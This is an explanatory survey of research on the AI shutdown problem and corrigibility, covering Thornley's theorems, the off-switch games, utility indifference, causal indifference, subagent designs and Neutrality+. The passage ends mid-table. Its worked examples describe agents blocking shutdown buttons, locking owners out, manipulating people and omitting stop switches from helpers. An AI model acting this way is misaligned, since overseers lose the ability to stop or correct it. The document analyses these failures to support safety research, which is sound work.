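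The general proof assumes completeness, Option Set Independence and transitivity. Suppose the agent would lose an amount e early on to gain ke later, and would refuse an extra e early on if it meant losing le later. By completeness, it must also find either continuing to run or stopping early at least as good as the other. If it finds continuing at least as good, it will sacrifice e to continue and collect the extra ke. If it finds stopping at least as good, it will turn down an extra e to stop rather than continue with le less. A more patient agent accepts smaller values of k and l, so it will sacrifice more to get the same later gain or avoid the same later loss.

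An agent with an occurrence goal and no deadline is indifferent to delay, so a robot whose goal is to make coffee values coffee tomorrow as much as coffee today. Suppose that blocking the shutdown button takes one step, that there will be no coffee if the robot shuts down, and that someone will press the button with probability p if the robot just does its work. Leaving the button alone multiplies the robot's chance of success by 1 − p, while blocking it only delays success by a step. The robot therefore blocks the button for any p above zero. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent would block it only if p were above 1/2, because each step of delay halves the value of success for that agent.

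Thornley regards impatience as a promising way to discourage interference, but it makes agents less useful, because much valuable work takes a long time to produce benefits. Developers would also have to make sure that interfering always required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

Designers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with shutdown. Thornley thinks this is worth trying but doubts it can provide real assurance. The aversion might be too weak to stop the agent when it has much more to gain from interfering than it ever had in training. It might also be too narrow, so that an agent that has learned not to block the shutdown button still makes threats, hides its behaviour or builds a decoy button.

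### Asking the agent to stop

Thorstad does not dispute the proof of the First Theorem, but he objects that nobody in Thornley's setting has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog picking something up on a walk. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it, but a conditional preference for dropping it if Thorstad tells him to. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only an agent's unconditional preferences, while people worry about an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.

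He therefore adds an earlier step, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. One effect of a request is to give the agent evidence that something will go wrong if it keeps running, so the agent may come to prefer P.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants what is good for the human but is unsure what that is. Suppose its planned action is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is harmful and will switch the robot off only if it is, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the robot wants the off-switch to work. This can happen even if all of Thornley's assumptions hold.

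A request also changes which history the agent is in. An agent that cares about what people want might not mind whether it has touched a button nobody has mentioned, but it would mind ignoring an instruction. After a request, two otherwise identical histories in which the agent treats the button differently also differ in whether it respected the person's wishes. In this part of the reply, Thorstad denies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

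Thornley's side can answer that how a shutdown request affects an agent's beliefs depends on the agent's goal. The coffee robot learns from a request only what it implies about coffee. If it concludes that the machine is probably broken, its chance of success might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, which is still better than the 0.1 it has if it shuts down. It would prefer to comply only if the request lowered its chance below 0.1. Even a robot that wants to help may not always wait for a human decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and finds that this gives the AI new incentives to disable its off-switch. An AI that knows something the human does not may expect the human to stop it by mistake.

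In addition, Thorstad's agent first acts after the person has decided whether to make a request, so it has no chance to prevent one. Suppose the coffee robot loses 1 unit of utility if it resists after a request. Once its owner has asked, complying is worth 0.1 and resisting is worth at most 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so it complies. But if there is a 0.5 chance that the owner will come in and ask, the robot's expected utility is 0.5 if it leaves the office door open and 0.9 if it locks the door, so it locks the door. Thorstad's statement of the problem does not allow the agent to prevent requests, so he needs an agent that cares about what its owner wants even when the owner has not made a request.

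Thorstad thinks it is reasonable to expect this in the cases that matter to him, where an agent is about to cause a catastrophe and someone emphatically warns it. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want, but an agent that sometimes doesn't could still heed such a warning. As Thorstad says, his dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". This is a good reason not to treat the First Theorem as an argument that catastrophe is likely. It is less reassuring if someone has built an agent with a narrow goal, because that agent may understand the warning and have no reason to heed it.

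### Giving the command priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, build a similar idea into a utility function. Their robot should never block its shutdown after a human has commanded it, and should never cause its shutdown without a command. They assume that preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task are independent, so that the robot's utility is a sum of two parts. They then prove that it can meet both requirements for every task only if the shutdown part depends on whether there has been a command. One such function is

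utility = value of the task + γ if the robot obeys the command, or + 0 if it does not

Here staying on without a command counts as obeying. The bonus γ must be larger than anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. As with a penalty for interfering with the button, any γ above 1 is enough for a single cup of coffee, but no fixed γ is enough if the number of cups has no limit. An infinite γ doesn't work either, because infinity plus 0.9 is no larger than infinity plus 0.1. An obedient robot would therefore have no reason to prefer a 0.9 chance of coffee to a 0.1 chance.

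Benavoli and colleagues solve this by giving up the Archimedean property, which rules out one value being infinitely larger than another. The continuity condition does this in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The robot has a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers that it compares in order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. It compares obedience first and considers the task only if there is a tie. No amount of coffee can outweigh disobedience, but among obedient actions the robot still chooses the one that makes coffee most likely.

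In their paper, Benavoli and colleagues attribute incomplete preferences to the human, whereas Thornley proposes them for the agent. People who must choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently each time, which makes them look irrational. In the paper's model, a robot that is certain what such people want will always evade their supervision. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore let people say that they cannot compare two options.

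Thornley's theorems do not assume the Archimedean property, so giving it up is not enough to escape them. The solution from Benavoli and colleagues works by making preferences depend on the command, as Thorstad's reply does. The robot is not neutral about shutdown, since it prefers U without a command and P with one. Like Thorstad's reply, the solution does not address what happens if the robot can influence the command, which Benavoli and colleagues treat as fixed. Obedience would then be worth the same with or without a command, so the robot would prefer to make sure that no command came, for the sake of the coffee.

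Absolute priority also causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that a lexicographic objective favours even an infinitesimal gain on the first priority over a large gain on the second. A robot that was 99.9% sure it had received no command might therefore keep checking and never make coffee, like MIRI's broom with its cauldron. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might similarly refuse to drive anywhere, because any drive could cause a fatal accident. They think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid much of this problem.

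Training is another obstacle. If the training examples do not record whether the human had commanded a shutdown, the robot learns whichever preference is more common in them and applies it everywhere. It either resists shutdown commands or shuts itself down without one. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building in the rule about obedience and letting the robot learn only the value of its tasks.

### Preferences that go in a circle

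In the forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, Audere (2023) shows that two attractive conditions conflict. Under "sane pure bets", if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility. Under "weak indifference", the agent prefers one action to another if it is better both given shutdown and given no shutdown, however the two actions affect the probability of shutdown. It therefore never accepts a loss in both cases just to make shutdown more or less likely.

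Audere's example is about bets on a war, but a commenter adapts it to shutdown. An AI can look dangerous to its evaluators, who will then probably shut it down, or look safe. It can also do long-term work, which is valuable if it stays on, or cautious work that people can interrupt without losing anything, which in this example is valuable if it shuts down. Doing cautious work while looking dangerous, or long-term work while looking safe, lowers the AI's utility by an extra 0.1.

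| Action | Utility if it stays on | Utility if it shuts down | Probability of staying on | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look dangerous, work long-term | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Look dangerous, work cautiously | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Look safe, work cautiously | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Look safe, work long-term | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions take the agent round in a circle:

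- If it looks dangerous, cautious work beats long-term work, by sane pure bets (0.8 against 0.1).
- If it works cautiously, looking safe beats looking dangerous, by weak indifference (better by 0.1 in both cases).
- If it looks safe, long-term work beats cautious work, by sane pure bets (0.8 against 0.1).
- If it works long-term, looking dangerous beats looking safe, by weak indifference (better by 0.1 in both cases).

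The agent is now back where it started, like the restaurant customer who pays to keep swapping pizzas. Audere shows how to construct such a case for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different utilities. An agent with such a utility function must therefore violate sane pure bets, weak indifference or transitivity. Unlike Thornley's Second and Third Theorems, this result does not assume completeness. An agent with preferential gaps can avoid the circle only by lacking one of its four preferences, and it then violates sane pure bets or weak indifference.

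An agent that maximises expected utility, including one with an occurrence goal, satisfies sane pure bets but violates weak indifference. If it could only work cautiously, it would prefer looking dangerous to looking safe, because the expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.1. But looking safe is better by 0.1 whether or not the agent shuts down, so in effect it gives up 0.1 in utility to make its own shutdown more likely.

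Commenters question whether either condition is desirable. One objects to indifference because a shutdown can be evidence that things are going badly. Another describes an AI whose job is to make people more intelligent. It could do careful studies or release a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Neither plan carries much risk of shutdown, so an AI that satisfies sane pure bets would prefer the virus.

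Giving up sane pure bets also causes problems. One commenter suggests an AI that cares only about what happens if it stays on. Audere replies that this AI would risk a million dollars to win one cent by betting that nobody will press the button. An agent whose utility function includes a correction that makes the pressed and unpressed branches equally good will accept similarly bad odds, however likely a press is. Thornley adds that such an agent violates Option Set Independence.

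## Making the pressed and unpressed branches equally good

The coffee robot prevents a press because coffee is more likely if it keeps running. A designer could cancel this incentive by adding a bonus of 0.8 to the utility of every history in which someone presses the button. The pressed branch is then worth 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, the same as the unpressed branch, and all three of the robot's options score 0.9:

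| What the robot does | Probability of a press | Expected utility without the bonus | Expected utility with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Prevents the press | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The robot now has no preference between the two branches, so it no longer has the reason to interfere identified by Thornley's First Theorem. Armstrong (2010) proposed this kind of correction in *Utility indifference*. The hard part is keeping the branches equally good as the robot acts and its prospects change.

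### Armstrong's formula

Armstrong imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a guard who will blow it up at the first sign of rebellion. An AI that planned to rebel would first take control of the explosives. If it did not mind being blown up, it would probably leave them alone, because dealing with them would only give its plan another way to fail. The designers don't know what utility the AI assigns to rebellion, so they can't set the utility of destruction to match it themselves. Armstrong's correction takes that value from the AI's own utility function.

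Let X be an event that causes shutdown if its result is 1 and not if its result is 0. Let E be a set of possible worlds that share the same history up to X, with E₁ the worlds in E where the result is 1 and E₀ those where it is 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities in the two groups, weighted by probability. The new utility function v is

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) in worlds where X = 1

v = u in all other worlds

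For the coffee robot, a shutdown history in which a colleague brings coffee now has a utility of 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.8, and one without coffee has 0 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. Their average is 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9, as required. The robot still prefers that the colleague brings coffee after it shuts down, but it no longer cares which result X has.

E, and therefore the correction, depends on the history up to X. If someone repairs the coffee machine and the robot's chance of success if it keeps running rises to 0.95, the bonus rises to 0.85.

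Armstrong would prefer X to be a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed, whatever the AI does or finds out. This would also avoid a division by zero. An average utility is a total divided by a probability, so if the AI worked out beforehand that X was certain to be 1, U(E₀) would be zero divided by zero, and the program might fail. Armstrong's second choice is a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

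A random event can still work as a shutdown button. Pressing the button could start a quantum measurement that has a 99.99% chance of letting the shutdown signal through. The robot would then value a press as if the signal were going to fail.

### When the agent has to choose to stop

The coffee robot's button switches it off directly, but Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent that could ignore its button. The agent takes one action, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It needs one utility function, U_N, for its normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down.

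The simplest design uses U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if the reward for shutting down is too low, or more likely if the reward is too high.

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how exact the balance has to be. He simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gains 2 units of utility for each petrol car it makes until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one it makes after that. It can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. The agent lobbies to delay the press if each electric car made afterwards is worth 1.5, and to bring it forward if each is worth 2.5. Holtman tried seven values for the electric cars, and the agent stopped lobbying only when the value was 2.

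Soares and colleagues therefore have the agent calculate the balance itself. After a press, its utility is U_S + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without a press. The second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. Suppose U_S is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. Then f is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so after a press the robot gets 0.9 for shutting down and −0.1 for carrying on. It shuts down, but has no reason to prefer being pressed. The correction can't affect the choice whether to shut down because it depends only on the first action, which the robot has already taken.

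### Compensation and disbelief

A designer could calculate the bonus once and leave it fixed, or have the agent recalculate it for each action, as f does. A bet shows the difference. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the owner will press the button, and the robot can bet that she won't. If the robot wins, it gets an extra coin for the machine, which raises its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.91. If it loses, it forfeits the colleague's coffee money, and the chance of coffee after shutdown falls from 0.1 to 0.

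| | Robot declines | Robot accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of coffee | 0.108 | 0.0091 |
| Expected utility with a fixed bonus of 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.8011 |
| Expected utility with a recalculated bonus | 0.9 | 0.91 |

With the fixed bonus, the robot declines a bet that cuts the chance of coffee by more than 90%, because it still counts what it would lose in the pressed branch. With the recalculated bonus, it accepts the bet, because the bonus rises from 0.8 to 0.91 to cover the loss. The bonus would rise to cover a loss of any size.

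Soares and colleagues prove this in general. Under their formula, the expected utility of a first action a is E[U_N | no press, a] in both branches, so the probability of a press doesn't affect the action's overall expected utility. Before the button's state is known, the agent therefore acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and is sure nobody will press the button.

A fixed bonus avoids this, but it doesn't keep the two branches equally good. Even an extra coin for the coffee machine would once again give the robot a reason to prevent a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery.

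Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use the term "effective disbelief" for planning as if an event will never happen. They distinguish this aim from a "seamless transition", in which an agent switches from one reward function to another without caring beforehand whether the switch will happen. An agent can show effective disbelief and still have accurate beliefs. If it gets the same reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it bets, it will bet on tails at any odds, as if it were certain of tails.

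Designers could instead make the AI actually believe that X will never be 1. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* warns that an advanced AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. Since it would still prefer not to be destroyed, it might then change those beliefs back.

### Buttons and successors

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep it working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch as one of the aims of this research, but the correction doesn't achieve it. Suppose the battery in the coffee robot's button is running down, and replacing it would lower the chance of coffee from 0.9 to 0.899. The robot wouldn't replace it. If the robot could raise the chance of coffee to 0.901 by using the battery to repair the coffee machine, it would take the battery out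 of the button.

The same reasoning applies to anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for the heavy machinery on a construction site. It won't spend even a moment making the machines stop when someone presses the button. The coffee robot might similarly build a helper, with or without a stop switch:

| | Helper with a switch | Helper without a switch |
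|---|---|---|
| E[U_N given no press] | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| E[U_S given a press] | 1 | −100 |
| Correction f | −0.050 | 100.951 |
| Expected utility in either branch | 0.950 | 0.951 |

The designer has set a penalty of 100 for a helper that carries on after a press, but f adds all of it back, so the robot leaves out the switch to gain 0.001. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the penalty. They see a conflict between two of their requirements, because an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button can't also give up some U_N to make sure that it can be stopped. They add that a different version of indifference, from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

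Holtman claims to have solved the problem with a correction that meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including the one about successors. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post about another design, a critic doubts this, arguing that Holtman's agent acts before a press as if it will pursue its normal goal for ever, so it should prefer successors that do the same. A defender replies that in Holtman's simulation, the agent could build a successor that resists shutdown but doesn't. The critic proposes a simpler test, in which the agent's only choice is between a machine that makes petrol cars for ever and one that switches to electric cars after a press. This tests the disagreement better than the full simulation does, because readers can work out the correction by hand.

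### Committing to a press after bad news

The correction can also give an agent a reason to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The correction gives the pressed branch the same value, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands.

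An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that people will press the button. It would also have a reason to stop people from shutting it down after it gets good news.

Armstrong's quantum trigger would prevent the trick with the arm. If a press only starts a measurement, the signal always has a small chance of failing, even after tails. The correction after tails then uses the average utility of worlds with tails and a failed signal, which is 0, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Without the measurement, a press is certain after tails, and a correction calculated at that point would involve Armstrong's zero divided by zero.

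### Routes around the button

An agent may be indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed and still prefer to avoid places where it can be pressed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with an AI that tries to learn what a person values. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the AI's reward function makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54 and so always take the risky action. The error therefore leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the AI can never be worth more than 2 to the person, they would do better without it, whatever orders they give.

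If the AI's code forces it to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then shut the AI down if it disobeys. This gives the person an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the AI can receive a shutdown order only in certain states, which Carey calls button states. If a faulty AI can reach its goal by a path that avoids these states, it takes that path, and the person's expected utility is negative again.

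Carey then adds a simple form of utility indifference, in which shutting down gives the AI the utility it would have expected from carrying on once it had reached the button state. If going around the button gives the AI slightly less utility than going to the button state, it goes to the button state and the person can still get 0.9. If going around gives it even slightly more, it avoids the button, and no strategy gives the person a positive expected utility. A small gain is quite possible, because the AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

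Designers could make the AI indifferent between the pressed and unpressed branches, but its goal would no longer determine which one it takes. Carey considers having it defer to the person whenever its options tie. It would then have to defer whenever it could shut down or affect the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of letting it act on its own.

Carey's examples show that the correction can fail, but not how often it would. They also depend on compensation that starts at the button state. Under Soares and colleagues' formula, the AI would compare the two paths as if the button were not pressed on either, but it would still take the path around the button if it offered a small gain.

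### Conditions under which indifference works

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when these methods succeed. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, meaning that it would shut down if asked.
- It ensures vigilance, meaning that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping the agent would be better than letting it continue.
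- It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on average.

The third condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable so that nobody will dare to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, the person's expected utility is at least 0, where 0 is a neutral result.

They then prove that, under four assumptions, utility indifference combined with a large enough penalty for ignoring a request produces a slightly weaker form of shutdown instructability. The weaker form covers only requests that can arise given how the agent behaves.

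| Assumption | How the coffee robot could violate it |
|---|---|
| Any first step that is best if there is no request keeps the person vigilant | It makes more coffee by misleading its owner |
| After any such step, the agent can still obey | It makes more coffee with a helper that has no switch |
| Whatever the agent does, the person might or might not ask for shutdown | It locks its owner out |
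| Shutting down is harmless on average, whatever the agent has done | It is carrying boiling water when it stops |

Only the third assumption is purely about probabilities, and it ensures that f never requires dividing by zero. The others require the agent's most productive behaviour to already be safe. Indifference removes the incentive to interfere with the button for its own sake, but it doesn't make the agent honest or easy to stop when that would get in the way of its work.

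In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, an AI can manipulate a person who is equally likely to want it on or off. Without manipulation, the person asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. Manipulation gives the AI slightly more utility if the person doesn't ask for shutdown, but it sometimes stops them from asking. An indifferent AI manipulates the person and then obeys them. The person's expected utility is −1/4, so they would have been better off if the AI had shut down.

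Carey and Everitt also propose maximising the reward among policies that meet the three conditions, which is sure to produce a shutdown-instructable agent whenever one is possible. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what the person values. Designers who knew that could give the AI those values directly, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

### Setting the button's state by assumption

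Another version, causal indifference, has the agent prepare for a request and for no request, while ignoring any effect that its actions have on which one happens. It maximises

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

where R_N is the reward for its normal work and R_S penalises a failure to shut down. The notation do(...) comes from the study of causation. It means that the agent imagines something setting the request from outside, and draws no conclusions about what led to it.

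This solves the helper problem. With a penalty of 10, a helper with a switch scores 0.950 + 0 and one without scores 0.951 − 10, so the robot includes the switch. The robot also no longer has a reason to build the arm, because the coin is still equally likely to land heads or tails if something outside the situation keeps the button up.

Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference gives full shutdown instructability under weaker assumptions. At least one obedient policy must exist, but the agent's most productive first step no longer has to leave it able to obey. The agent's best policy must still keep the person vigilant and be safe to interrupt. The AI in the counterexample also manipulates the person under causal indifference, because it gains by doing so in the branch without a shutdown request.

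In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, Jessica Taylor (2016) describes a way to build such an agent. A hidden three-sided die nearly always leaves the button alone, but has a tiny chance of jamming it and an equal chance of pressing it. The AI cares about its normal goal only if the die jams the button, and about shutdown only if the die presses it. Whether anyone tries to press the button makes no difference in either case, so the AI has no reason to influence people's choice. Taylor expects the AI to put off important decisions until it has seen the button's state, and to gather resources in the meantime.

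The first problem is that the AI will make bad bets. Suppose the owner reaches for the button half the time, and the button goes down exactly when she reaches for it. The AI plans as if the two events were unrelated, so in effect it assigns a probability of 0.25 to the owner reaching for the button and the button not going down. It would pay up to 0.25 for a ticket that pays 1 in that event, although the true probability is almost zero.

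The second, more dangerous problem is that the AI has a reason to manipulate its owner into leaving the power on. It cares about its normal goal only in worlds where the button jams, and if the button jams while she is pushing it, she will try to stop the AI some other way, perhaps by cutting the power. Taylor considers telling people not to use other methods if the button fails, but thinks this would be brittle and unrealistic. A quantum trigger has the same problem, because an AI that plans for a failed signal has to plan for what people do next.

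### Two subagents with different assumptions

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell divide the agent into two subagents. One has the goal of getting coffee and plans as if an outside intervention will keep the shutdown button unpressed. The other has the goal of shutting down and plans as if an outside intervention will press the button. The agent takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action.

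The two subagents can easily make a deal. The coffee subagent agrees to hand over control if the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent agrees to hand over control if it isn't. Each is sure it won't have to hand over control, so each thinks it has given up nothing. Once the button's state is known, one of them has full control, so the agent shuts down if the button has been pressed and makes coffee if it hasn't. Before then, the shutdown subagent can veto a helper that has no shutdown switch, because the helper would keep running after a press.

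Wentworth and Lorell also expect the agent not to manipulate the button, since neither subagent thinks anything can affect it. This is the claim they are least sure of. One commenter challenges it with three equally likely scenarios. In the first, someone presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both subagents get 0 in each. In the third, the AI wins a lottery and gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the coffee subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The commenter argues that both would agree in advance not to press it:

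| Plan for the third scenario | Coffee subagent's average, given no press | Shutdown subagent's average, given a press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0 | −3 |
| Don't press | 3 | 0 |

The reply is that these averages treat the button's state as evidence about which scenario has occurred, but the subagents don't. If each subagent sets the button's state by assumption, all three scenarios stay equally likely. The coffee subagent then expects 2 and the shutdown subagent −2, whichever plan they choose. The commenter accepts that the calculation used ordinary conditional probabilities. The reply answers the lottery example, but Wentworth and Lorell still think bets with outside agents might give the AI a reason to influence the button.

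Several commenters object that each subagent has to be badly wrong about the chance of a press. One reply is that a subagent can plan on this assumption without believing it, as in causal decision theory generally. A subagent could then know the true probability and still ignore it, but the agent would still lose money to anyone who bet on the real connection between the owner's hand and the button. A suggested remedy is to add a third subagent that uses the true probabilities and cares only about winning bets inside the agent. Nobody in the discussion knows whether this subagent would give the agent a reason to influence the button.

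The vetoes might also block long-term work. Suppose an investment loses 1 now and gains 10 at every later step, while the default action gives 0 throughout. The shutdown subagent assigns probability 1 to the agent stopping after the first step, so it expects only the loss. Its own utility function need not count that loss, but designers then have to write one that lets the subagent accept useful work and still makes it veto dangerous successors.

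Bargaining raises similar problems. Wentworth and Lorell want to give the coffee subagent most of the bargaining power, so that the agent is useful until someone presses the button. A commenter doubts this is possible when either subagent can threaten to veto everything unless it gets an equal share. The commenter suggests vetoes that only sometimes work, but thinks the threats would remain. If the default action is to do nothing, the shutdown subagent may also be content to veto every proposal. It will cooperate only if some other action is better for it than doing nothing, and Wentworth and Lorell leave open what that action would be.

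The design doesn't give the owner a button she can rely on, either. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, because each expects the reading to favour it, so the agent will protect the wire that connects the button to its controls. But neither subagent thinks that a person pushing the button has any effect. The agent might lock the button in a vault to protect the wire, and the shutdown subagent would have no reason to object.

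## Ignoring how likely each length of life is

Utility indifference makes the branch where the shutdown button is pressed and the branch where it isn't equally good, so the correction to the agent's utility has to change whenever either branch gets better or worse. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between the two branches, however good or bad they become. It still has preferences about what happens within each branch, but it ignores how likely each branch is.

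### No preference between different lengths

Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The length of a trajectory is how long the agent runs before it shuts down. An agent satisfies POST if:

1. it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
2. it has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

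Suppose the coffee robot satisfies POST, and consider three trajectories:

- X: it runs for one hour and no coffee arrives.
- Y: it runs for two hours and no coffee arrives.
- Y⁺: it runs for two hours and coffee arrives.

The robot prefers Y⁺ to Y, but it has no preference between X and either of them. No single utility function can represent this, because X would need the same utility as both Y and Y⁺, while Y⁺ needs a higher utility than Y. The robot's preferences are therefore incomplete, so Thornley's Second Theorem, which assumes completeness, does not apply. In effect, the robot has a separate occurrence utility function for each length of life.

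An agent that satisfies POST has a preferential gap between trajectories of different lengths, much as a person might have one between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown. A big enough pay rise in one career would make the person prefer it, but Thornley points out that no improvement to a trajectory, however large, can make the agent prefer it to one of a different length.

### From random choices to neutrality

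An agent that chooses randomly between a short life and a long one might also choose randomly between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world assigns every length some probability, perhaps a tiny one, whatever it does, so it never chooses a length outright. If it assigned a length zero probability, no evidence could ever change its mind, and it would bet everything it had against that length for no gain. Allowing and resisting shutdown are therefore lotteries over the same lengths with different probabilities, and the agent can prefer one to the other.

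To work out that preference, Thornley extends POST to lotteries. Under the extended condition, the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths. Developers could train agents to satisfy this condition directly, or it could follow from POST and three further conditions. First, the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the one to some possible result of the other. Second, its preferences are never circular. Third, if it has any preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it has them in the clearest cases, where one lottery will almost certainly turn out better and can't turn out worse.

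He then adds the principle that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds among options it has no preference between. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make the wheel favour one of them. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lives of different lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. The result is a condition Thornley calls Neutrality, which says that if two lotteries cover the same lengths, and one is better given some length and at least as good given every other, the agent always chooses that one.

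His example is an agent that wants paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the numbers of paperclips within each column, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both, and allows it. Thornley expects most cases to work like this, because an agent nearly always has to give something up to resist.

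### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine which option to choose when one is better for a short life and the other for a long one. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user can take $1 now, or invest and receive $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the money earns $1 whether its life is short or long. Investing earns $0 if its life is short and $3 if it is long.

Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, that covers such cases. Besides Neutrality, the derivation needs three things:

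- For each length, the agent's preferences among lotteries of that length satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, which gives a utility function u_l for each length l.
- The agent's preferences are transitive, and replacing part of a lottery with an equally good part that has the same probabilities of each length makes no difference.
- A common scale links the utility functions. A gain in a short life counts as equal to a gain in a long one if the agent is indifferent between a half chance of a short life with the first gain and a half chance of a long life with the second.

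The agent then always chooses lottery X over lottery Y, if they cover the same finite set of lengths, when

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l), summed over all lengths l

where X_l is what X offers given that the agent's life has length l. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length, P(l | X). Neutrality+ leaves this probability out.

The proof moves utility between lengths until Neutrality applies. The two options can be written as pairs, with the short life first: investing is (0, 3) and taking the money is (1, 1). Compare investing with a lottery that has equal chances of each length and offers (0, 2.8). Investing is at least as good for both lengths and better for one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to the lottery. Moving 1.1 from the long life to the short one turns the lottery into (1.1, 1.7), and the common scale makes the agent indifferent to this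 change. The new lottery is better than taking the money for both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it. By transitivity, the agent prefers investing to taking the money.

The lengths don't have to count equally. If developers want a short life to count half as much as a long one, they can set the scale so that an extra dollar in a short life matters as much as an extra 50 cents in a long one. But the agent's actions must not change these weights. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die, though the agent can still know that its actions affect its chance of shutdown.

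For an agent that cares only whether E occurs, the quantity to maximise becomes

Σ w_l × P(E | l, a), summed over all lengths l

where w_l is the fixed weight of length l. Suppose both lengths have a weight of 1, and the coffee robot can again block its button with its tray:

| What the robot does | Chance of a press | Coffee if pressed | Coffee if not pressed | Overall chance of coffee | Sum under Neutrality+ |
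|---|---|---|---|---|---|
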